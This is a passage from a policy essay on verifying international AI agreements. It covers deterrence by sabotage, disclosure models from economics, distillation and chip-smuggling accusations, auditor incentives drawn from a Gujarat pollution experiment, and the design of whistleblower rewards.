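In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) similarly expect AI powers to act on their own intelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate its rivals, and that a state that lost control of one could endanger everybody. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems close to succeeding. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

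They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spying on a developer's communications, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training or making its chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on those facilities.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

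Each state would hold back because it expected others to start escalating. The basic version doesn't require a treaty or an arbiter who has to be convinced. A state can expect to lose its project "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so a mistaken belief could cause as much damage as a correct one. A third country that wanted its two larger rivals to fight could try to plant signs of a dangerous project for one of them to find.

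The victim would also have trouble with evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without software bugs, which gives saboteurs cover. If its run failed, State B might mistake an accident for an attack or blame the wrong rival.

"Superintelligence Strategy" suggests several ways to make the standoff safer. States would put large data centres far from cities and explain in advance how they might escalate. They would also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they "need not rely on espionage alone" when deciding whether a project was dangerous. AI systems might eventually inspect code on site and release only a verdict on compliance.

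States may not behave this way. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China's attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together these give about 25%. The figures are personal judgements, but confidence falls quickly when a prediction depends on several uncertain steps. Delaney adds that even if such a standoff emerged, its stability would depend heavily on verification, because a state that couldn't confirm its rival's restraint would feel pressure to break out first.

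### How well rivals can see each other's progress

Sabotage can deter a dangerous project only if rivals notice the project in time and don't attack harmless ones. In the AI Frontiers commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that both conditions are harder to meet than the proposal assumes.

Spies can track chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with its R1 model, which it developed with much less infrastructure than leading American models required. Progress might also come in bursts too fast for intelligence services to follow, or be spread across many laboratories and sites. The espionage itself could cause a crisis, since a spy who learns how far a rival has got can also steal its methods.

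In Arnold's example of a false alarm, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, the United States mistakes this for a race to superintelligence and begins sabotage, and China retaliates. He also expects states to release false information that makes their projects look less advanced than they are. A state worried about sabotage would have good reason to do this. A rival that saw through the deception might then discount truthful reassurances too.

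Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence. They agree that it could lead to early or mistaken escalation, but argue that their measures would make this less likely than in an unmanaged race. They also dispute the claim that rivals would have little time, saying that most projections allow months to years between AI fully taking over AI research and the arrival of superintelligence. Hendrycks is editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, which published both sides of this exchange.

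The reply is reasonable as a comparison between a managed race and an unmanaged one. But it doesn't help states interpret an ambiguous satellite image, and the more stable versions of deterrence that Hendrycks and Khoja describe depend on transparency, which would make spying less necessary. They themselves see deterrence as a way to bring states to verified agreements.

An agreement like Daley's would suffer less from this observability problem. State A would have to estimate how much computing State B had done, for which chips and electricity are relevant evidence, but not how close State B was to a breakthrough. But as algorithms improved, a run below the threshold could become dangerous, and State A might then want to act on intelligence about a lawful project.

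### Relying on rivals to police each other

National intelligence, one of the six layers of verification proposed by Baker and colleagues, can work without the cooperation of the state being monitored. Large AI projects involve many people whom a foreign service might recruit or overhear. OpenAI's GPT-4 report named 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's Gemini report named 1,254. But a government running a secret project could use a smaller, carefully vetted team, and automation may reduce the number of people it needs.

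Most states couldn't run such operations against China or the United States. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third state might trust the United States to verify and enforce China's compliance, since doing so would serve American interests, and might trust China to do the same to the United States. They also list the difficulty of verification by third parties as a disadvantage of national intelligence.

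Relying on states' own intelligence works better when they find no breach than when they allege one. The United States has a strong reason to look for Chinese breaches, so if it finds none, that is some evidence that China is complying. But this motive doesn't ensure that it will report honestly, since the United States, like any rival, could also gain from a false accusation.

Suppose a third state initially thinks there is a 20% chance that State B is in breach. The table uses invented figures for three ways State A might behave.

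| State A's behaviour | Accuses if there is a breach | Accuses if there is none | Chance of breach after an accusation | Chance of breach after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searches hard and is usually honest | 90% | 5% | 82% | 3% |
| Searches hard but often accuses falsely | 90% | 45% | 33% | 4% |
| Often accuses falsely and often keeps quiet | 50% | 25% | 33% | 14% |

The interest that Baker and colleagues describe helps explain the 90% in the first two rows but gives no reason to expect the 5%. If State A often makes false accusations, its silence can still be reassuring, but an accusation raises the chance of breach only from 20% to 33%.

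In the bottom row, silence is also less useful as evidence. State A might stay silent to protect a source or a trade deal, or because it is hiding an undeclared run of its own and wants to avoid an exchange of accusations. If both rivals were cheating, a third state could hear nothing from either and wrongly conclude that both were complying.

Letting the accuser enforce the agreement makes a false accusation more tempting, because State A could impose the penalties it wanted without convincing anyone else. It might hesitate if other states were likely to uncover the deception and distrust its next warning. It would have the least reason to hesitate if it expected one successful accusation to end the agreement.

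Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. Those countries' governments might find it easier to trust an accusation if their own citizens had questioned the witnesses. But State A would still run the office and could keep the interviewers away from a witness who contradicted its case.

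## The case for hearing rivals with opposed interests

If State A kept the interviewers away from a witness who contradicted its case, State B would have good reason to find her and bring her to the arbiter. Courts rely on this incentive when they let each side call its own witnesses and question the other side's. On this view, an arbiter can do without unbiased sources if it hears rivals who want opposite verdicts, because each will reveal what the other leaves out.

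The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They concluded that a shrewd and well-informed arbiter may need to hear from only one party. Opposed interests mainly protect an arbiter who is neither shrewd nor well informed.

### When one party is enough

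In this model, a party can withhold what it knows or report it vaguely, but it can't lie, because the arbiter can verify whatever it reveals. For example, a host whose run used 2.4 times the agreed limit could truthfully report that it used between zero and three times the limit.

Suppose the host can prove the exact size of its run and wants the arbiter's estimate to be as low as possible, because penalties rise with size. If the arbiter responds to a vague report by estimating 1.5 times the limit, the middle of the reported range, any host with a smaller run will prove its true size. Only hosts with runs between 1.5 and 3 times the limit will then give the vague report, and if all sizes are equally likely, those runs average 2.25 times the limit. Once the arbiter raises its estimate to that average, hosts with runs below it also have a reason to prove their size, and the average of the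 rest goes up again. This continues until the arbiter takes the vague report to mean three times the limit, the largest size it allows.

A host that expects this treatment will prove its exact size even if it is in breach, because it would rather be held responsible for 2.4 times the limit than for three times. Through this process, which economists call unravelling, the arbiter learns the host's exact size from a single source, even though that source badly wants an acquittal.

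To reason this way, the arbiter has to know what the host could have shown and which verdict the host wants. An arbiter who doesn't know that State B rents chips in a third country won't notice that State B's report covers only domestic sites. And if State B wanted to look powerful, it might prefer a high estimate, so a vague report could be hiding a small run.

### What a rival adds

An arbiter who takes reports at face value can still reach the truth if a rival has the same evidence. Suppose the arbiter always picks the middle of the remaining range. State B reports that its run of 2.4 used between 0 and 3, so the arbiter estimates 1.5, and State A gains by proving that the run used at least 2.4. That narrows the range to between 2.4 and 3 and raises the estimate to 2.7, so State B gains by proving that the run used no more than 2.4.

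When two rivals have opposed interests, one of them wants to correct the estimate of compliance whenever it is wrong. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) describe the general condition, which is that some party must want the truth known, whatever it is.

Extra sources don't give this protection if they all want the same verdict. State B's laboratory, its cloud provider and the company that sold it chips might all prefer a finding of compliance. A trusting arbiter could hear all three and still estimate 1.5.

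Competition can reduce disclosure when each party can reveal only its own information. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given customer. Half the customers always buy the more promising drug, and the other half buy only if they think it will probably work. If each company lets customers find out whether its drug works for them, each sells to 34% of customers, compared with 25% if neither does. But a company that reveals alone sells to only 20%, while its silent rival sells to 40%. Each company does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so customers learn nothing. If each company could also reveal how well its competitor's drug worked, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. For an AI agreement, the example favours rules that let rivals collect evidence about each other over rules that rely on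 each state to publish its own records.

Rivals may also investigate harder than a neutral body would. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 1999 result by Dewatripont and Tirole, who assumed that gathering information takes effort the employer can't observe. Under that assumption, hiring two advocates for opposite sides either produces more information or costs less in pay than hiring one unbiased investigator.

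But when opposed parties speak in turn, each may hold back evidence it would like to reveal, because revealing it would provoke the others into revealing more. Two states that are both cheating, for instance, might stay silent about each other's breaches.

### When a party may have nothing to show

Unravelling also requires the arbiter to know that the host has evidence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, build on a 1985 model by Dye, in which a party has evidence only some of the time and can't prove that it has none. A silent host might be hiding a large run, or it might have lost its logs. The arbiter has to average over both possibilities:

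*estimate after silence = (share of silent hosts with no evidence × average of all runs) + (share of silent hosts hiding evidence × average of the hidden runs)*

In the earlier example, every size from zero to three times the limit is equally likely. If 75% of hosts have usable records, the arbiter's estimate of a silent host's run settles at twice the limit. Hosts that can prove a smaller run do so, and hosts with larger runs stay silent. Half of the silent hosts then have no records, and their runs average 1.5 times the limit. The other half are hiding runs that average 2.5 times the limit. The table gives results for other shares of hosts with usable records.

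| Hosts with usable records | Estimate after silence (times the limit) | Chance that a silent host complied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 3.0 | 0% |
| 90% | 2.3 | 11% |
| 75% | 2.0 | 17% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 24% |

Without any report, the arbiter would have put the chance of compliance at 33%, so silence still counts against the host in every row. But silence no longer justifies assuming the worst, even if only one host in ten lacks records. This benefits the hosts with the largest runs, since they can pass for hosts that lost their logs. An agreement could remove much of this advantage by making it a breach to lose the records.

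Kartik and colleagues find that when revealing or concealing evidence affects a party only through the verdict, adding a rival doesn't change what the host reveals. The arbiter simply gains whatever evidence the rival has. The result changes when disclosure harms the host in other ways, as when a drinks company has to give away a secret recipe by listing its ingredients, or a state has to show how much computing power it can mobilise. A host that is undecided about accepting this harm knows that the arbiter will judge its silence too harshly. It also expects the rival's evidence to move the arbiter closer to the truth without the host having to disclose anything, so it has less reason to speak. The arbiter can end up worse off than with one source, even though the two parties want opposite verdicts.

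The effect reverses when a party loses more by hiding evidence than by showing it. An undecided host then expects the arbiter to judge its silence too kindly, and a rival's evidence would remove that advantage. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that US regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for not reporting hundreds of death and injury claims. Fines like this, or rewards for insiders who expose hidden records, would make hearing both sides more useful. The case for hearing rivals therefore holds even when evidence is missing, as long as a party doesn't lose more by showing evidence than by hiding it.

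### When sources share a bias

Some evidence is only someone's word, such as an engineer's account of what a training run was for. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies two experts who know the truth but can't prove it and who speak one after the other. The decision-maker gains nothing from consulting the second expert if both are biased in the same direction, but always benefits from hearing both if their biases are opposed. An arbiter who has heard State A's unsupported claim should therefore learn little when an ally that also wants a breach finding repeats it.

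Sources that share a bias can be more useful than sources with opposed interests when they have records they can show. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a 2013 model by Bhattacharya and Mukherjee in which each source may lack evidence, and the decision-maker sometimes does best with two sources that have identical, extreme preferences.

One plausible reason to hear from both rivals is that silence from both is hard to explain. If State B's laboratory and its cloud provider each have a 75% chance of holding usable records, and they keep them separately, there is only a one in 16 chance that neither has any, so an arbiter would have good reason to be suspicious if both stayed silent. If both stored their records on the same server, though, the second party's silence would add no evidence to the first's.

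### When parties can falsify reports

Milgrom and Roberts rule out forgery, but *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari 2022) allows it. In its model, two opposed parties both know the truth and can misreport it at a cost that grows with the size of the lie.

A simplified example shows why the size of the lie matters. Suppose State B gains 10 by avoiding a breach finding and loses 1 for each tenth of the limit by which it understates its run. If the run was 1.5 times the limit, State B can pass it off as 0.9 times the limit and lose only 6, so it gains by lying. If the run was three times the limit, a lie that lost State B 10 would only bring the reported figure down to twice the limit. State B would still be found in breach, so it has no reason to lie.

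Vaccari finds that some misreporting occurs in every equilibrium. In some equilibria the arbiter always learns enough to decide correctly, but these depend on the arbiter holding implausible beliefs. In the more plausible ones, the arbiter learns the exact truth only some of the time, and more often when the truth is far from the point where its decision would change. In extreme enough cases both parties report honestly, even though they want opposite verdicts. Opposed testimony is therefore most useful for flagrant breaches and clear compliance, and least useful for runs close to the limit. When the two reports recommend different verdicts, the arbiter can infer that the truth lies between them and that at least one party is lying. Authentication would make a false log harder to produce and bring the dispute closer to Milgrom and Roberts's model.

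An alleged smuggling scheme shows how deception can take more effort as its scale grows. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, the people accused sold about $2.5 billion of servers to OBON, a company in Bangkok, and shipped them to China. To fool compliance officers, they allegedly used a hair dryer to remove stickers from genuine Nvidia products and put the stickers on dummy servers.

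Moving a sticker is easy, but OBON would also have needed 100 megawatts of data-centre space, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres. US officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON didn't have the space. Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country was not a "red flag".

The possibility of falsification also strengthens the case for an inspectorate. Shin showed in 1998 that hearing two opposed sides is always better than a neutral inquiry when the parties' evidence is verifiable, but he suspected that the result depended on that assumption. Vaccari confirmed this by showing that a neutral inquiry can do better when parties can falsify their reports.

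*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) compares ways of consulting people who can lie, but only at some loss to themselves. It recommends hearing opposed parties in public, one after the other. Of the simplest arrangements, only this one is both efficient and robust to collusion. In an AI dispute, State A would publish its accusation and State B would then answer it publicly, instead of each briefing the arbiter in private.

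### Accusations of model copying

American AI companies have accused Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Companies routinely distill their own models, but many forbid competitors to do so.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek. Anthropic also described repetitive prompts aimed at particular abilities. When Anthropic released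 a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

An outsider can check that the three figures add up to the total, but this shows only that the accusation is consistent. Anthropic has the records of the accounts and conversations. The repetitive prompts are reasonable evidence that someone was training a model, but weaker evidence of who. Some of the traffic allegedly went through other companies' cloud services, whose logs could independently corroborate the accusation.

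Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it accused of distillation, and Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's AI progress. It used the accusation to defend those restrictions, Liu (2026) reported for CNN in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* OpenAI had made similar allegations in a memo to a US congressional committee earlier that month, and in September it accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI's logs would count as a second source, but both companies would benefit from the same finding.

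The replies barely addressed the facts. CNN asked all three laboratories for comment, but its report included no answer from them. DeepSeek had also not responded publicly to OpenAI's allegations.

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. Chen and Zhang's article in China's *Global Times*, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), reported that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment. It quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation was common in the industry and that the allegations were meant to hold back China's technology. This is a fair challenge to Anthropic's motives, but it doesn't address who controlled the accounts. ClawBeat's summary of press coverage, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026),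 reported that by September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories.

An arbiter shouldn't treat the laboratories' silence as an admission. A company that had nothing to do with the accounts would struggle to prove it. It could show the arbiter its training data, but this might expose its methods.

### Accusations of chip smuggling

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre operator, involves more evidence that outsiders can check. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises a *New York Times* investigation published in October 2025. Megaspeed had spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors and had allegedly made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Nvidia, which profits from such sales, denied that Megaspeed had Chinese ties.

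Megaspeed also denied any illegal transfers in a December 2025 statement, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies 'illegal transfer of AI chips' to China*. The company said that the US Commerce Department, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites in the previous six months and found no evidence of violations.

The American inspection would be the most persuasive of the three, because the US government wanted to catch smugglers, while Nvidia stood to gain from a clean result. But Mint's *Jensen Huang controversy* points out that the account of the reviews comes from Nvidia itself. An arbiter would need to ask the Commerce Department what it found.

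Hindustan Times also describes trade records from a commercial data company. They show that Megaspeed's sister company in Malaysia bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026. This was a surprising amount for a small, little-known business, but purchase records don't show where the chips ended up.

In November 2026 Bloomberg reported on documents that recorded restricted chips in China. According to Engadget's *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips*, the company Shanghai Longteng had used its servers as collateral for financing and had to give the Chinese government details of the hardware. It listed 52 servers with Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The documents also covered 22 H800 servers that Dell had sold to another Singaporean company, Aperia.

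These filings are better evidence than an accuser's statement, because the company wrote them to get financing and had no reason to help prove smuggling. But a borrower can gain by exaggerating its assets, so an arbiter would still want someone to inspect the servers.

The filings are weaker evidence against Megaspeed itself. A former Megaspeed executive had founded Shanghai Longteng but left it in 2017, and the documents didn't say whether she had helped obtain the chips. Megaspeed had also shown investors a picture of the Shanghai facility that housed the servers and described it as the company's largest. These links justify an investigation, but they don't show that Megaspeed supplied the chips. Even at half a million dollars each, the 74 servers would also be worth only $37 million, less than 1% of the Malaysian company's purchases.

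Later that month, Tom's Hardware reported in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* that Megaspeed was on a blacklist and under criminal investigation, neither of which is a verdict.

Outsiders had much less evidence for judging a December 2025 claim about DeepSeek. Unnamed sources said smugglers had taken apart servers in Southeast Asia and reassembled them in China, giving DeepSeek several thousand banned Nvidia chips. Nvidia said it had seen no substantiation and that such smuggling "seems far-fetched", according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled Nvidia Chips*. Without a named witness or a published document, outsiders could only weigh the word of anonymous sources against that of Nvidia, which had a financial interest in selling chips.

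## How pay and protection affect what auditors and whistleblowers report

The unnamed sources who accused DeepSeek of using smuggled chips were hard to believe partly because outsiders didn't know what the sources stood to gain or lose by speaking. An agreement can settle some of these incentives in advance by specifying who pays auditors, what happens to employees who report their employers, and whether false reports are penalized. Such rules try to change people's motives, which hearing from rivals with opposed interests does not. The strongest evidence that this can work comes from factories in India.

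### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to both the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

Factories, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, despite safeguards that looked strict. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no audit company could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

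Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities, with about half randomly assigned to the new rules.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor? | The factory | The researchers, at random |
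| Who paid? | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees per audit |
| Who checked the readings? | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% without warning |
| Did accuracy affect pay? | No | From the second year, when pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated some measurements at factories under the usual system. The auditors reported airborne particles above the legal limit at only 7% of these factories, while the repeat measurements showed 59% above it. The auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the repeat measurements put only 19% in that range. Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors reported. An auditor who doesn't measure anything still has to report a number, and a narrow pass attracts little attention.

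Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the usual system falsely showed compliance. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit companies worked under both systems at once and reported violations more often under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the change. Some false reporting continued under the reformed system, where auditors reported 39% of factories as just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

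Factories in the reformed system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the fall, most of which was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was above ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was below one and a half times the limit. The size of the fall is uncertain, because it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if a few extreme readings are capped.

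The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay. Reported pollution under the reformed system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when the bonuses began, though other changes at that time could have contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each reform depends on the others. If factories can still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and without repeat checks, an auditor could take the higher fee without reporting accurately. They also warn that the colleges might begin to collude with auditors if the system ran longer than two years.

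### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. This one-page voluntary document commits each company to working with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the company's safety controls work. The accord doesn't limit training or bind any foreign state, but the auditors working under it would be obvious candidates to check compliance with a future international agreement.

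The accord does not name the auditors or set detailed standards for their tests, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it also does not create a common auditor appointed by the government. The company therefore chooses its auditor, as a Gujarat factory did, and presumably pays for the audit. The reports go to a committee of the company's board. This is weaker than the old system in Gujarat, where the regulator at least received a copy.

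Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could agree to examine very little, or assess controls it had helped to design, and still issue a favourable report. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Both writers make their living from auditing and might gain from rules that keep out cheaper rivals, but the prices in Gujarat suggest that undercutting is a real problem.

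Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews. The reviews resemble Gujarat's repeat checks and could help a lot if the reviewers did their own tests. Qualifications alone would probably do less, since Gujarat's auditors already had them. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the Trump administration's AI task force has met the signatories and set a deadline for the external auditor, but this doesn't ensure that the auditor will be independent.

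Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. These evaluators would see far more than someone who visits three days a year, but they would also work day to day alongside the people they were judging. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Embedding therefore makes it more important that someone other than the company chooses the evaluators, pays them and decides whether they stay.

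A version of the Gujarat system for an AI agreement might have every host pay into a fund run by the inspectorate. The inspectorate would draw auditors by lot from an approved list, pay them a fixed fee and send a second team to repeat some of their work. Three differences would make this harder than in Gujarat:

- **There would be fewer audits.** With a 20% chance of a repeat check, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance that someone repeats at least one of them. An auditor who falsifies a single report on a seven-week training run has only a 20% chance. The inspectorate might have to repeat every important audit.
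- **A training run ends.** The colleges in Gujarat usually returned about ten days after the auditor, and the factory was still running. A second AI team could repeat the work only if the host had kept its checkpoints and logs.
- **Auditors have nationalities.** Drawing lots stops State B's laboratory from choosing a friendly auditor, but not if every auditor on the list depends on State B's government. The inspectorate could instead pair auditors from rival states, who would have opposed interests.

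The emissions results also suggest a limit to what better audits can do. If states punished only enormous breaches, accurate reports might deter those but leave a host free to exceed the threshold by a little.

### Two plans for protecting insiders

Auditors see what the host shows them, so they may miss an undeclared run that employees know about. Baker and colleagues propose a formal programme that would let employees report violations to the monitor confidentially. The reports would not be public and would cover a narrow, agreed range of subjects, so that an employee could reveal a breach without disclosing the model's design.

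Employees would regularly meet the monitor's staff in person, which would make it harder for the host to suppress whistleblowers. If everyone attends, going to a meeting also doesn't identify anyone as an informer. Employees could privately view some of what their employer had declared, because an engineer may know that 5,000 chips were used all summer to train a model without knowing that her employer reported them as idle. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards are further options.

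Besides AI researchers, potential witnesses would include construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers, who may know about a hidden data centre. A host that tried to defeat the technical checks would need people to find flaws in chips, tamper with them or alter their designs. One interviewee with experience of chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a design change, because it requires several approvals.

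MIRI's draft treaty concentrates on what happens to an insider after she speaks. The table compares the two plans.

| | Baker and colleagues | MIRI's draft treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can report? | Employees | Employees, contractors, officials, suppliers, researchers and others with relevant information |
| How do they report? | Regular meetings, and possibly anonymous reports | Secure channels to the new agency, anonymous if they wish |
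| Can they see the employer's declarations? | Yes, some of them | The draft's whistleblower rules don't provide for it |
| What protects them? | Confidentiality and regular contact | A ban on retaliation, void non-disclosure agreements, and asylum for them and their families |
| Is there a reward? | Possibly | The draft mentions "incentives" but sets no payment |

The plans would work well together, since one helps an employee notice a breach and the other gives her a place to report it. Both depend heavily on the host's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that a state could run a whistleblower programme without it, but would then lose the regular meetings. MIRI's draft makes mistreating a whistleblower a violation of the treaty, although this may do little to deter a host that is already hiding a training run.

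The draft protects people who report "in good faith", whether they go to the agency or to a member state. An honest engineer fooled by planted files would keep her protection, which seems right. But she could take her story directly to State A, and the arbiter would then have to consider whether State A had coached her. Requiring her to speak to the agency first would give the arbiter an earlier account to compare with later ones, though she might trust a foreign government more than a new international body.

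### How large a reward should be

Offering money may persuade a frightened insider to speak, but it may also tempt someone to invent a story. One way to separate true reports from invented ones is to pay only if investigators independently confirm the claim.

Suppose that reporting costs a person *K*, including the risk to her career and safety. Investigators confirm a true claim with probability *c*<sub>1</sub> and a false one with probability *c*<sub>0</sub>. Someone with a true claim can expect to receive *c*<sub>1</sub> times the reward, so reporting pays if that exceeds *K*. Someone with a false claim can expect only *c*<sub>0</sub> times the reward, so lying doesn't pay if that is less than *K*. The reward should therefore satisfy:

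*K ÷ c<sub>1</sub> < reward < K ÷ c<sub>0</sub>*

If reporting costs $1 million, and investigators confirm half of true claims and 2% of false ones, the reward should be between $2 million and $50 million. With a reward of $10 million, on average an honest insider would gain $4 million and a liar would lose $800,000.

This range is wide because investigators rarely confirm a false claim. Planted evidence makes false confirmations more likely. If State A's agents hide a rack of chips in the warehouse before the engineer reports it, the inspectors will find what she described. The table shows how the range shrinks as false confirmations become more common, with the other figures unchanged.

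| Chance of confirming a false claim | Smallest useful reward | Largest safe reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $2 million | $50 million |
| 10% | $2 million | $10 million |
| 20% | $2 million | $5 million |
| 40% | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| 50% or more | $2 million | No reward works |

A host can also narrow the range by obstructing inspectors, which raises the smallest useful reward. If inspectors could confirm only 10% of true claims, that minimum would rise to $10 million. If they also confirmed 10% of false claims, no reward would be both useful and safe.

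The reward may encourage informants to plant evidence. An engineer with access to her employer's chips could start an undeclared run one night and report it the next morning. The inspectorate could reduce this risk by requiring confirmation from evidence that the informant couldn't have arranged alone, such as a building with 5,000 chips. A file on a server wouldn't be enough, because she could have put it there herself.

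The calculation also assumes that honest and dishonest informants face the same costs. An impostor living safely abroad might risk only $50,000. With a 2% chance of false confirmation, any reward above $2.5 million would then attract him, while an honest insider would still need at least $2 million. Protection that mainly helps real insiders can again widen the range of rewards that attract them but not impostors. If safe travel and a ban on retaliation lowered the insider's costs to $200,000, a reward of just over $400,000 would be enough for her.

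Asylum, unlike a conditional payment, is valuable to an informant even if nobody ever confirms the claim. A person who wants to leave State B may therefore gain from a false report without receiving any money. The Iraqi informant known as Curveball was an asylum seeker when he invented his account of mobile weapons laboratories. But if asylum had to wait for confirmation, an honest engineer could end up in prison before it was granted. It would be safer to protect her at once and make only the money conditional on confirmation.

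Penalties for lying would help too. If a proven fabricator had to pay $5 million, and investigators could prove 20% of fabrications, a false report would cost another $1 million on average. With a 20% chance of false confirmation, the penalty would raise the largest safe reward from $5 million to $10 million. It should require proof of deliberate fabrication, because half of the true claims in the example also go unconfirmed, and punishing the people who made them would deter honest reporters.

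### Agents posing as insiders

A reward rule can't deter someone a government already pays to lie. State A might send an agent who claims to have worked in State B's laboratory, or recruit a real employee and give her a false story. The employee's work records would be genuine, and most of what she said about the building would be true.

State B could also send false informants. One might report a secret cluster at an empty site, so that inspectors waste a visit and grow sceptical of the next tip. Under MIRI's limit of 20 inspections a year, five such reports could use up a quarter of the total. Another informant might use the reporting channel to learn what the monitor already knows.

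The regular meetings that Baker and colleagues propose offer some protection against false witnesses. If the monitor has met a laboratory's staff twice a year, a stranger who claims to have worked there for five years should be suspect. But State B could leave the staff of a secret project off its list, so a genuine witness to the worst kind of breach might also be a stranger. In both cases, the monitor could ask about details it has already verified, such as the layout of a room or the date of a power failure, though a well-briefed agent might still answer correctly.

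Anonymity makes impostors harder to detect. It also makes sources harder to count, since one person could send five messages that look like corroboration. As a reasonable compromise, a few inspectorate staff could know each informant's identity and tell the arbiter only how many separate people had come forward and what access each had. The arbiter would have to trust those staff, and a leak of their files could endanger every informant.

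### Silence under pressure

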